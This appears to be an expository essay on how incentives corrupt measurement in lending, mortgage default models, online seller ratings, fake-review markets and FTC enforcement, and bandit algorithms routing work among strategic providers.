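A merger had left the bank with two personnel computer systems, and it changed the pay of officers on one of them because that was easy. The officers were therefore not chosen at random, but in 2004, before the change, the two groups had received similar applications and made similar loans. This let Agarwal and Ben-David compare how each group's lending changed the following year.

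Officers on volume pay made 31 percent more loans, and their average loan was 15 percent larger. They did this by approving more of the applications they already had and lending more on each, not by finding new customers. According to the paper's abstract, they also attracted new applications, but the paper's tests found no significant increase in the number or quality of applications. In 17.4 percent of their loans, they approved more money than the borrower had asked for, compared with about 3.5 percent in the comparison group. They also decided about three days faster than the usual 40 or so.

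Within a year, 5.2 percent of their loans were at least 90 days overdue, compared with 4.2 percent of the others, a rise of about 24 percent. The interest rates on the loans did not rise to cover it. The one-point difference is an average over all the loans, including those the officers would have made anyway. If the additional loans accounted for all the additional defaults, about 8 percent of them defaulted, twice the usual rate. The true figure is probably lower, because the larger loan sizes also contributed to the defaults.

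On paper, the approved borrowers looked as good as before. Agarwal and Ben-David explain the defaults by distinguishing hard information, such as credit scores, from soft information, such as what an officer learns by interviewing a business's owner. When officers were paid by volume, outside credit scores counted for nearly twice as much in approval decisions, while the weight on the officers' own risk ratings fell by two-thirds. Nobody recorded what officers thought of applicants, but the researchers infer from the pattern of defaults that officers overlooked bad impressions when an application looked good on paper.

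Two safeguards failed to prevent it. A branch manager, whose career depended on sound credit decisions, sat with the officer on the committee that approved each loan. The bank also reviewed approvals afterwards, but a reviewer reading a file may see little of what the officer heard in the interview. A third check, monthly monitoring by the bank's risk managers, ended the trial. In early 2006 they reported that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank put everyone back on salary. The loans ran for five years, and even with monthly monitoring the bank took about a year to find the problem.

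### Paying for good loans

The New England bank never tested a bonus for repayment, so its experience is weak evidence about incentive pay in general. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) compared several kinds of pay in an experiment with loan officers at a commercial bank in India. Rewards for volume again led officers to approve more applications and make worse loans. But officers with strong incentives tied to loan performance put more effort into screening and made more profitable decisions.

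The two studies had similar findings on volume pay, and the Indian experiment also showed that officers can screen better when they have a reason to. However, incentives are easier to get right in an experiment than in a branch, because the researchers control which applications the officers see and when they are paid. Most real jobs have delayed pay and limited liability, which caps what an officer can lose on a bad loan, and Cole and his colleagues found that each reduced the benefit of the incentives.

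Heider and Inderst (2012) offer a theoretical explanation for why so many banks reward loan volume, even if performance pay works better. In their model, loan officers must both find borrowers and honestly pass on soft information about them. As competition grows, finding borrowers matters more, but a bonus for finding them makes officers less willing to report anything that would stop a loan. The bank may then do best to ignore soft information, approve loans on hard information alone and treat its officers as salespeople, knowing that it will lend too much as a result. The New England managers also acted under pressure from competitors, though they dropped the scheme once they saw the defaults.

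### Borrowers who leave no record

A lender sees defaults only among the people it approves. Machine learning researchers call this the selective-labels problem (a label is the recorded outcome a model learns from).

One lender in the table approves only people with long records. It would break even on a group in which one borrower in six defaults, since five repaid loans earn $5,000 and one default loses the same amount. People with short records default less often than that, so lending to them would be profitable. But if the lender believes a fifth of them would default, it will refuse them all. Its records will then never show the mistake, and its 2 percent default rate will look like good judgement.

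The records can also mislead a lender that does approve some of the group. Suppose it interviews the 300 applicants with short records. It approves the 200 who make a good impression, of whom 10 default, and refuses the other 100, of whom 20 would have defaulted. Its records show a default rate of 5 percent for people with short records. A model fitted to those records would predict 15 defaults if the lender approved all 300, but there would be 30.

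The model was accurate on its own data, but it went wrong because interviews had screened out many of the worst risks and the data did not record the interviews. A lender that stops interviewing because its model predicts well removes the screening that those predictions depended on.

### Default models in the mortgage boom

Something similar may have happened on a large scale in American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. Lenders securitised many of these loans, selling them to be pooled and turned into bonds for investors. The securitised share of new subprime loans grew from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006.

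In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue that this changed which information lenders had reason to collect. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value, so they priced loans on those figures. They could not verify a lender's impression that the borrower was about to lose a job, so they would not pay extra for careful interviews.

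In a simple version of their model, an interview costs the lender c and saves it an average of L in losses if it keeps the loan. If the lender will sell a share α of its loans and does not know which, the interview is worth at most (1 − α)L to it. With c = $100 and L = $300, the interview is worth $210 to a lender that sells 30 percent of its loans, so the lender conducts it. If the lender sells 85 percent, the interview is worth only $45, so it skips the interview. Borrowers approved at a given credit score are then riskier as a group, because nobody has screened out the ones who would have failed the interview.

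The researchers first looked for signs that lenders had come to rely on hard information. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates on new loans. By 2006 they explained almost half. Rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where an interview should matter most. In the published version of the paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) write that lenders have an incentive to make loans that rate well on the information they report to investors, even when the unreported facts are unfavorable.

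They then fitted a standard statistical model to loans issued between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitised about 35 percent of subprime loans. The model estimated the chance of default within two years from the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and the type of loan, with separate estimates for borrowers who documented their income and those who did not. Applied to later loans, it predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error grew. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted, and the model's predictions were on average 7.8 percentage points too low, which is more than half the actual default rate.

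Falling house prices, the obvious rival explanation, cannot account for the 2004 loans, because national prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. Falling prices clearly mattered for loans issued in 2005 and 2006, so the researchers made the test harder. They refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, then also added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known.

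| Year of loan | Error of model fitted to 1997–2000 | Error when refitted each year | Error when also given later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

Refitting reduced the error a good deal, but a model that learns only from finished two-year histories will lag behind lenders whose habits are still changing. Accounting for house prices removed much of the remaining error. About a quarter of the original error remains for 2006, and some of that may still be due to house prices, because statewide averages would miss steeper falls in particular towns.

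Two further results favour the incentive explanation. From 2003 onwards, the errors were larger for borrowers who had not documented their income than for those who had, although both groups lived in much the same places. When the researchers fitted the model to the earliest loans and tested it on undocumented loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off, the average error was close to zero.

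The rating agencies used similar models. In November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent. Economists call this sort of failure the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Goodhart had made a similar point about monetary targets a year earlier.

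In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) doubt that securitisation was the main cause. They tested models on mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders kept. Both the traditional model and machine-learning methods predicted poorly when applied to loans from a different period, even after 2008, when private securitisation had almost vanished. Kiefer and Mayock think such models are unstable because the link between what a lender knows at the start and what later happens to the borrower keeps changing. For example, buyers who put little money down in a boom may be wrong about where prices will go over the next few years.

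This shows that default models can fail without any change in lenders' incentives. It does not show that incentives were harmless in the boom, and the New England trial suggests that they can make a model fail on their own. Agarwal and Ben-David fitted a default model to the bank's 2004 loans and tested it on its 2005 loans. The model still predicted defaults among the borrowers of salaried officers, but its predictions had no relation to who defaulted among the borrowers of officers on volume pay in the same region and months. The bank kept all of these loans, so securitisation played no part. The failure was concentrated in unusually large loans, which suggests that it was partly extremal, like the tutoring company's twenty-point gain.

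### The dispute over the score of 620

Rajan and his colleagues studied a whole market over ten years in which much else changed. A sharper test would compare nearly identical borrowers whose loans differ only in how easily a lender can sell them. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, believed that borrowers with credit scores of 619 and 620 allowed this comparison.

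Most American lenders use credit scores from FICO, and a higher score means a lower risk. According to Keys and his coauthors, the firms that bought mortgages for securitisation used a rule of thumb that made them much more willing to buy loans to people scoring 620 or above. Lenders could therefore expect to be left with more of their loans to people scoring 619, which gave them more reason to screen those applicants carefully. Among securitised loans with little documentation, borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often than borrowers just below, despite their slightly better scores. The researchers concluded that securitisation had weakened screening by subprime lenders.

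Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that defaults jump at 620 but attribute the jump to underwriting guidelines. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy American mortgages, told lenders to use such cutoffs in deciding how closely to examine an application. The rule then spread through lenders' software. On this account, lenders examined a 619 applicant more closely because they were following the guidelines, and they would have done so whether or not they expected to sell the loan.

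The share of loans sold helps distinguish the two explanations, because it should rise sharply at 620 if ease of sale caused the jump. Keys and his coauthors could not check this with their main data, which contained only sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included loans lenders had kept. In those records, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 and again at 660, but the share sold did not.

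Keys and his coauthors replied that this analysis combined two separate markets, which would hide a jump in sales in the private one. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought in one market, private firms bought in the other, and only the private firms used 620 as a buying rule. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, since both kinds of buyer had owned 18 percent of the loans in one of their samples at different times. They also found a jump in defaults, with no jump in sales, among loans too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. And lenders kept using the cutoff in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down.

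The argument then turned to loans with little documentation. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data on both sold and kept loans and reported that securitisation did affect screening for these loans in the subprime market. They found effects from both how quickly lenders could sell a loan and how many they sold. Bubb and Kaufman object to singling out this group because how much documentation to require is itself part of screening, and choosing loans by the outcome under study can create a spurious difference. Their published article, Bubb and Kaufman (2014), concludes that credit-score cutoffs cannot show whether securitisation weakened screening.

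Neither side has conceded. Bubb and Kaufman's argument about the cutoff is stronger, because a comparison that depends on ease of sale needs to show that ease of sale changed there, and in their data it did not. Their result removes one piece of evidence against securitisation but does not show that it was harmless, because the wider pattern that Rajan and his colleagues found does not depend on the 620 cutoff. Bubb and Kaufman also conclude, more hopefully, that large buyers could influence how lenders screened. Lenders securitised 65 percent of all new American mortgages in 1993, nearly as large a share as in 2006, without a similar wave of defaults.

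### Routing by approval rate

Software has widened the time gap between approvals and defaults by making approvals faster. Kiefer and Mayock describe systems that can accept or reject an application for an unsecured loan, and set the loan's price, almost instantly. Lenders still have to wait for borrowers to stop paying before they can count defaults.

A loan marketplace passes applications to lenders and typically earns a fee when a loan results, so it has a reason to favour lenders that approve often. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a month. Lender A would approve 500 of them, and 20 of those borrowers would default. Lender B would approve the same 500 and 100 more, and 48 would default. A router that uses only approval rates sends every application to B. If defaults take a year to show, B will have made 7,200 loans before the first month's results are in, and 576 of them will default.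 A would have made 6,000 loans with 240 defaults. Of the loans that only B would make, 28 percent end in default, though B's overall default rate of 8 percent may not look alarming.

Payment companies can route by approval rate too. When several banks can process a shop's card payment, software can pick the one whose payments card issuers accept most often. Fraud comes to light later, when a cardholder disputes the payment. A processing bank could raise its rate by holding back payments it expects issuers to decline. If issuers accept 900 of its 1,000 payments, its rate is 90 percent. If it holds back 50, including 10 that issuers would have accepted, the rate rises to 93.7 percent and the shop loses 10 sales.

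The documented harm in lending comes from loan officers on volume pay, and the evidence about lenders that sold their mortgages is strong but disputed. Gaming of approval-rate routers is a possibility inferred from the incentives, which differ somewhat from those of loan officers. A loan officer on volume pay loses nothing when a borrower defaults, but a lender that keeps its loans bears the losses from lax approvals, whatever the router rewards. The risk is greatest where whoever gains from an approval can pass the loss to someone else, as a lender does by selling the loan.

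### Delayed pay, shared losses and random approvals

The simplest fix is to hold back part of the reward until the loans have had time to default. With a clawback, the bank pays at once and takes the money back after a default. Both tie pay to repayment, but in the Indian experiment, deferring pay weakened the incentives that had improved screening. A bank has to choose between a prompt bonus based on poor information and a late one that officers care about less. Clawbacks also work only if the officer still has the money and the bank can recover it.

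Contracts between lenders and investors often contained a version of the clawback, which required lenders to buy back loans that defaulted soon after the sale. According to Rajan and his colleagues, this requirement typically lasted three months, about as long as JTPA's 13-week follow-up. A window that short might catch a borrower who never made a payment, but their study counted defaults over two years.

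Another approach is to make the lender keep part of the risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required lenders, or the firms that package their loans, to retain a 5 percent interest in the mortgages they securitise. In the earlier example, the $100 interview prevents $300 in losses, so a lender that bears 5 percent of them saves only $15 by interviewing. It would have to bear a third of the losses to break even on the interview. Retaining 5 percent may discourage loans that are almost certain to fail, but on these figures it would not bring back costly screening. Investors can add audits and detailed lending rules, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did, although rules can cover only what a lender can document.

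Payers can also trust their models less when incentives change. Rajan, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* (2009), said that regulators and rating agencies need time to learn how the numbers have shifted, and should be extra conservative until they do. Rajan acknowledged that it is hard to notice the shift while it is happening. Kiefer and Mayock trained their models on loans from both good and bad years, which generally made the traditional model more stable but did little to stabilize the machine-learning method they tested.

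None of these repairs lets a lender learn about the people it refuses. It has to approve some of them, and it learns most by choosing them at random. (Routing software must likewise send some work to providers with little data on their performance.) The lender in the first example could approve 30 of its 300 applicants with short records by lottery. If the group's true default rate is 10 percent, it should expect three defaults and will earn about $12,000. If the true rate is 30 percent, it should expect nine and will lose about $24,000. It breaks even at five, so it might decide to lend to the whole group if no more than five default. This rule would be wrong 7 or 8 percent of the time in either case. If the true rate is 10 percent, correctly deciding to lend to the group would earn $120,000 on every later thousand applicants.

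The lottery must be random. If officers choose the 30, they will choose people who interviewed well, and the result will describe those people instead of the whole group. The lender must also leave these loans out of any bonus based on defaults, or its officers will have a reason to keep the riskiest applicants out of the draw. The lender will still wait a year or more for the result, and the economy or its officers' habits may change in that time.

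## Online marketplaces that rank sellers by customer ratings

An online marketplace can hear from a customer within days of a sale, while a lender may wait a year to learn whether it approved the right borrower. Ratings also cost little to collect and come from the people the marketplace wants to please. However, customers gain little from rating accurately and sometimes have reasons to rate generously, to lie or to leave no rating.

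A seller's income can depend on customer ratings. They affect where a product appears in Amazon's search results, and employers on freelance sites see a worker's average score when they first screen applicants. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) reports that Uber and Lyft drivers with anything less than five stars risk removal, and that almost 95 percent of Airbnb hosts average 4.5 stars or more. Over 90 percent of the eBay sellers in one study had ratings that were at least 98 percent positive.

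High ratings may partly reflect good service, since marketplaces do drive out bad sellers. But customers may also give them because they fear an angry seller will retaliate or don't want a driver to lose work. Some customers give five stars in exchange for a refund. Others never leave a rating, and *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) notes that buyers are less willing to leave one after a bad experience than after a good one.

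### Ratings that rose faster than satisfaction

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large marketplace where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33 to 85 percent. Ratings also rose on the four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data, including a home-rental site.

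Ratings might have risen because freelancers improved. To check, the researchers used the comments employers wrote alongside their ratings as a second measure of satisfaction. Comments were under less pressure to rise because freelancers can complain more easily about a missing star than about a lukewarm tone, and employers cannot rank freelancers by their comments. The researchers trained a model on early comments to predict the stars that accompanied them, then applied it to later comments. Its predictions estimate the stars later employers would have given under the early standards.

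The average rating rose from 3.96 stars at the beginning of 2006 to 4.86 ten years later, but the rating predicted from the later comments was only 4.25. Warmer comments therefore account for 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise. The other 0.61, about two-thirds, is reputation inflation, in which employers gave more stars for the same satisfaction. The share depends on the method, and an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, put it at 35 to 45 percent or more. Both estimates may be too low, because comments can become inflated too. Employers who called the work "terrible" also became more generous, giving it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

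### Private and public feedback

By 2014 the marketplace was also asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promising to keep the answer private. About 15 percent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", yet fewer than 4 percent gave a public rating of three stars or less. Of those who would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28 percent gave four or more stars in public. Almost no employers praised a freelancer in private but criticised them in public. Over the following nine months, private scores fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose.

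Filippas and his coauthors argue that employers avoid giving bad ratings because a bad rating reduces the freelancer's future income, and employers feel part of that loss as guilt or as fear of trouble. In their model, employers give failed work a good rating if the share of the loss they feel is at least as large as the value they place on honesty.

Suppose half of all freelancers succeed at 80 percent of jobs and the other half at 20 percent. A successful job is worth $100 to the employer, and freelancers can charge whatever employers expect their work to be worth. If everyone rates honestly, a freelancer can charge $68 after a good rating and $32 after a bad one. Suppose also that giving a bad rating feels to an employer like losing a third of what the freelancer loses, and that the employer values honesty at $5. A bad rating would then feel like losing $12, so the employer gives a good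 rating even when the job fails. If all employers do this, every freelancer has a good rating and can charge only $50, the expected value of work by a freelancer picked at random. An honest bad rating would now lower the freelancer's price by $18. A third of that is $6, which is still more than $5, so the employer still lies.

This version of the model has only two ratings, but ratings on a five-star scale can inflate step by step. Once most freelancers have five stars, four stars becomes a bad rating, so an employer who doesn't want to harm a freelancer has to give five.

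In March 2015 the marketplace announced that it would publish an average of each freelancer's private scores. It updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so freelancers could not tell who had given which. Employers who feared only retaliation could therefore still be candid, but those who did not want to hurt a freelancer's prospects now had a reason to inflate their scores. Private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of written comments barely changed. The gap between actual scores and those predicted from the comments grew by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale.

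That effect is small compared with the rise in public ratings over a decade, although the researchers' preferred estimate shows the gap still widening each month. They attribute the effect largely to employers' guilt about harming the freelancer, but say freelancers may also have begun telling employers that the private scores now mattered. In either case, employers answered the private question more candidly when nothing depended on their answers.

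### What an inflated rating still tells a buyer

Inflated ratings remain useful as long as good and bad work get different ratings. Employers' private answers allow a rough check of whether they do. Based on figures from Filippas and colleagues, about 81 percent of employers gave a public rating above 4.75 stars, and only about 5 percent of those employers said privately that they would not rehire the freelancer. Among employers who gave 4.75 stars or less, about 57 percent said they would not.

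An employer who knows that ratings are inflated can learn a lot from a 4.5, which a newcomer might mistake for praise. Inflation is a bigger problem at the top of the scale, where it makes the best freelancers hard to distinguish from adequate ones. The researchers found signs that ratings on the marketplace had become less informative over time, and they note that no statistical correction can separate freelancers who all have the top score.

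One way to reduce rating inflation is to change the words on the scale. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports a randomised trial of scales with strongly positive phrases, such as "the best I have ever hired", on a large freelance marketplace. A merely satisfied employer may hesitate to choose that phrase but would happily give five stars. The new scales curbed inflation and made ratings substantially more informative. Filippas and his coauthors expect changes to a rating system to help only for a time, because employers who want to spare freelancers a bad rating will learn which phrase now counts as bad.

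When raters withhold criticism out of fear, a marketplace can protect them. eBay stopped sellers from retaliating against buyers who left negative feedback, and research based on Maryam Saeedi's doctoral thesis found that the marketplace's overall quality improved. Buyers therefore benefited even though eBay's scores remained very high. Airbnb also tried to protect raters by hiding each side's review until both were in, but this reduced five-star ratings by only 1.2 percent. Hiding reviews doesn't address the reluctance guests may feel to hurt a host after staying in their home.

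### Counting silent buyers on eBay

eBay showed shoppers each seller's "percent positive", which ignored sales without feedback. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis looked for information in the missing ratings by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions. They called the result "effective percent positive". Chicago Booth's *Making Bid for More Accurate eBay Seller Profiles* illustrates the difference between the two measures with two sellers.

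| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 120 | 150 |
| Positive ratings | 99 | 99 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 1 |
| Silent buyers | 20 | 50 |
| Percent positive | 99% | 99% |
| Effective percent positive | 82.5% | 66% |

Buyers who leave no rating may be unhappy. Suppose sellers A and B each have 99 positive ratings and one negative rating, but A has had 120 buyers and B has had 150. If nine in ten of each seller's happy buyers leave a positive rating, each seller has had 110 happy buyers. The other 10 of A's buyers (8 percent) and 40 of B's (27 percent) were unhappy, but the usual score, the share of ratings that are positive, is 99 percent for both.

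The inference fails if the two sellers' customers have different habits. Perhaps B sells cheap cables, and only two-thirds of its happy buyers bother to rate them. In that case 149 of its 150 buyers could be happy, and the new measure would penalise B for selling something dull. It is safest for comparing sellers of similar goods. (Some vendors of customer-service AI make the opposite assumption and count a silent customer as a success.)

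Nosko and Tadelis tested effective percent positive in an experiment on eBay's search results. For one group of shoppers, they changed the ranking algorithm to move sellers with higher scores up the page, while a control group saw the usual ranking. Shoppers in the first group were more likely to come back and buy on eBay again. This is stronger evidence than a rise in ratings would have been, because shoppers may rate a seller highly out of politeness but are unlikely to spend more money for that reason.

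The sellers in the experiment could not see their score, so they could not game it. If eBay announced that it ranked sellers this way, many would press silent buyers for feedback. Seller B would need 25 more positive ratings to match A. On the first set of assumptions, only 11 of its silent buyers were happy, so it would have to persuade or bribe at least 14 others to leave positive ratings.

### Buying five-star reviews on Amazon

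Many Amazon sellers pay for positive reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio had research assistants join private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and tracked about 1,500 of the advertised products between October 2019 and June 2020. The groups were easy to find by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". In 2020 the researchers counted about 23 active groups on an average day, with about 16,000 members each, though some people belonged to several.

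The seller asked a recruit to find the product by searching for keywords, because a direct link might have alerted Amazon. The recruit bought it, ideally waited ten days, and posted a detailed five-star review, often with photos. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15 percent of products, the seller also paid a commission, averaging around $6. Amazon marked these reviews as verified purchases because the reviewers had bought the product.

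Sherry He and her coauthors calculate how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of one fake review. Their example compares two $25 products, one that costs $15 to make and a better one that costs $20. For each review, the seller gives away the product and loses about $4.37 in tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's commission, so the review costs $19.37 for the lower-cost product and $24.37 for the better one. An ordinary sale earns $8 on the first and $3 on the second. The seller therefore needs 2.4 extra sales of the lower-cost product to recover the cost of a review, compared with 8.1 of the better one. These figures leave out the risk of getting caught, but they suggest that fake reviews are most profitable for goods that are cheap to make.

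After sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, the average rating in new reviews rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. The number of reviews per week roughly doubled, and sales were still higher more than a month later. Sellers might have cut prices or advertised at the same time, which could also have raised sales. Amazon deleted a large number of reviews during one short period, which allowed a cleaner comparison. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletion lost most of the benefit but otherwise behaved like other buyers of fake reviews. Comparing the two groups showed that the fake reviews themselves had raised sales.

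Some economic theory suggests that buying reviews could be harmless. A good new product has no ratings, and a few bought reviews, like advertising, might bring it customers who then praise it honestly. In a model by Chrysanthos Dellarocas, under certain conditions, mainly the better sellers buy reviews, which makes the manipulated ratings more informative to buyers than honest ones. The products in the Facebook groups also had good ratings at first, although earlier fake reviews may have raised them. They averaged 4.4 stars before the first post the researchers saw, compared with 4.2 for competing products.

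After sellers stopped buying reviews, their sales and average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, including for new products. Those one-star reviews focused more on product quality. If sellers had been buying reviews just to give good products a start, customers should have stayed happy, so the researchers conclude that most of these products were of low quality and that buyers were misled. Ratings are an imperfect measure of how much money those buyers lost, and the study covers only sellers who recruited openly enough for a research assistant to find them.

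Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews on these products, and the deletions seemed well targeted. But they came more than 100 days late on average, and by then the sellers had made their extra sales.

### The American ban on fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, brought in a rule against fake reviews in October 2024. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the rule bans writing, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or what they experienced, and it covers AI-generated reviews and star ratings without text. Sellers may still offer a discount for a review, but may not require the review to be positive. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.

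Enforcement of the FTC's Consumer Review Rule began slowly. In December 2025 the agency sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) says the conduct included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and that the companies had five business days to confirm a plan to comply. When the letters went out, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case. That case involved a company called Growth Cave and was mainly about false earnings claims.

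Larger cases followed in 2026. In April, according to *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson and Meador, 2026), the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of breaking the rule. The FTC later announced that the company and its two principals had agreed to pay $750,000. The payment, which also settled the health claims, equals the maximum penalty for about 14 violations. In May the government sued Premium Home Service, a supposed local repair business. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports allegations that the business employed no technicians and that its staff and their relatives had posted five-star reviews.

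A company can also mislead buyers with genuine reviews by hiding the bad ones. A product with 80 five-star and 20 one-star reviews averages 4.2 stars, but the average rises to almost 4.6 if the seller hides half of the one-star reviews. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that the fashion retailer SHEIN would pay $100 million to settle FTC claims that it had, among other things, suppressed negative reviews and broken shipping promises.

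The TruHeight case is also one of the first to involve reviews written by AI. *There Should Be a Price to Pay for Knowingly Lying to Consumers*, from the watchdog Truth in Advertising, says the complaint described thousands of fabricated reviews, some written by employees and others by chatbots. One case doesn't show how common this is. Chatbots should matter most where anyone can post a review, or where the seller runs the site, as TruHeight did. They save much less money in the Amazon scheme, where the main expense is the product each reviewer has to buy.

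The FTC has been more lenient with companies that make the writing tools. In 2024 it barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering to generate reviews. Mondaq reports that the FTC has since dropped that order, after deciding that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A seller who posts a fake review written with such a tool still breaks the rule.

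## Software that learns which provider to send work to

Amazon and eBay rank sellers and let the shopper choose, whereas a router is software that chooses the provider itself, thousands of times, and adjusts to the results. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a router for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. When an agent needs a service, such as a search tool, the router picks one from a set of interchangeable options.

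Computer scientists call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds must decide which arm to pull next. In routing, each provider is an arm, and the router gets a result only from the provider it picked. It has to balance exploration (trying providers to find out how good they are) against exploitation (giving work to whichever looks best so far).

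The usual score for a routing rule is its regret, the number of successes it loses compared with sending every job to the best provider. If provider A succeeds in 60 percent of jobs and provider B in 55 percent, each job sent to B adds 0.05 to the regret on average. A router that splits 1,000 jobs evenly between them has a regret of 25. Under a good rule, regret grows much more slowly than the number of jobs, so the average loss per job shrinks towards zero.

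### Upper confidence bounds

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules are optimistic about providers they have rarely tried. A standard version, UCB1, works as follows.

1. Give each provider one job.
2. For each provider, calculate its average result so far, r, and count the jobs it has done, n.
3. Add an allowance for uncertainty, √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of jobs so far.
4. Send the next job to the provider with the highest sum, record the result and return to step 2.

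The allowance shrinks as a provider does more jobs and grows slowly while the provider gets none, so UCB1 eventually sends every provider more work. After 1,000 jobs, the calculation might look like this.

| Provider | Jobs done | Success rate | Allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.60 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| B | 400 | 0.55 | 0.186 | 0.736 |

A gets the next job. If B had done only 300 of the 1,000 jobs, its sum would have been 0.765 against A's 0.740, and B would have got the next job instead. As long as the records match the true success rates, B ends up with about 360 of the first 1,000 jobs but only about 5,400 of the first 100,000. The regret is about 18 after 1,000 jobs and about 270 after 100,000.

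### What a better record is worth

Now suppose B fakes some of its results, raising its recorded success rate from 55 to 65 percent. A router that relies on recorded success rates will send B nearly every job. Out of every 1,000 jobs, the payer will get about 550 successes instead of the 600 that A would have delivered, but its records will show about 650.

If each job brings a provider $2 in profit, 1,000 jobs are worth $2,000. B has to fake 100 results to get those jobs, so faking is profitable for B if each fake costs less than $20. A needs slightly more than 50 fakes to overtake B, so A would pay up to almost $40 for each.

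If fakes cost $5 each, neither provider has reason to stop there. B can afford up to 400, which would raise its record to 95 percent. A can match that with 350, which would cost $1,750 and leave it $250 of its $2,000 profit. The payer would then get the better provider, but A's record would show 95 percent when its true rate is 60 percent.

### Faking on a limited budget

B has to keep faking results to stay ahead, because its record is an average and early fakes count for less as it does more jobs. If B fakes 100 results early and then stops, its record after n jobs is 0.55 + 100/n, which falls to 60 percent after 2,000 jobs. By then the payer has lost 100 successes, one for each fake.

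*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) proves a similar general result. In the paper's model, each provider wants as many jobs as possible and can alter its own results up to a fixed total. Under a UCB rule, the regret due to each inferior provider is at most about three times that total, or the ordinary regret from learning if that is larger. Similar limits apply to two other common rules, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. ε-greedy usually picks the provider with the best record but occasionally picks at random. Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each provider and picks the provider with the highest.

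Under UCB, a provider does best to spend its whole budget at the first opportunity. Feng and his coauthors simulated three providers with true average results of 5, 8 and 10 over 10,000 jobs, and the payer's losses rose roughly in line with the total budget. Thompson sampling performed best of the three rules.

This is reassuring only if the budget is small compared with the number of jobs. The Amazon sellers' budget was limited because they had to pay for each fake review, but a provider that discovers wording an automated checker always accepts may have no limit, since it can reuse the wording with no extra effort. If B can fake ten points indefinitely, the payer will keep losing about 50 successes per 1,000 jobs.

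### Providers that hold back value

Faking leaves the work itself unchanged, but providers can also give the payer less. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models this case. Each job produces a private reward for the provider, who decides how much to pass on to the payer and keeps the rest. The payer sees only the amount passed on. The provider might be a contractor, or an investor managing someone else's money.

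Suppose A's jobs are worth 1 each and B's are worth 0.8. If they compete, A passes on slightly more than 0.8, wins nearly every job and keeps about 0.2 from each, while B earns nothing. If neither passes on anything, the router gets the same result from both and will probably split the work evenly. Averaged over all jobs, A earns 0.5 per job and B earns 0.4. Both earn more than they would by competing, and the payer gets nothing.

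Low regret does not prevent this. Regret is the difference between what the payer received and what the best single provider passed on, so it is zero when every provider passes on nothing.

The low-regret guarantee even helps sustain the arrangement. Suppose each provider's jobs are worth 1 and each provider can see what the other passes on. Each plans to pass on nothing until the other passes on something, and to pass on everything from then on. If A breaks the deal to win more work, B starts passing on 1 per job. Whatever A keeps from its later jobs is then exactly what the payer loses by not using B. That loss is regret, which the algorithm keeps low, so A can gain very little by breaking the deal.

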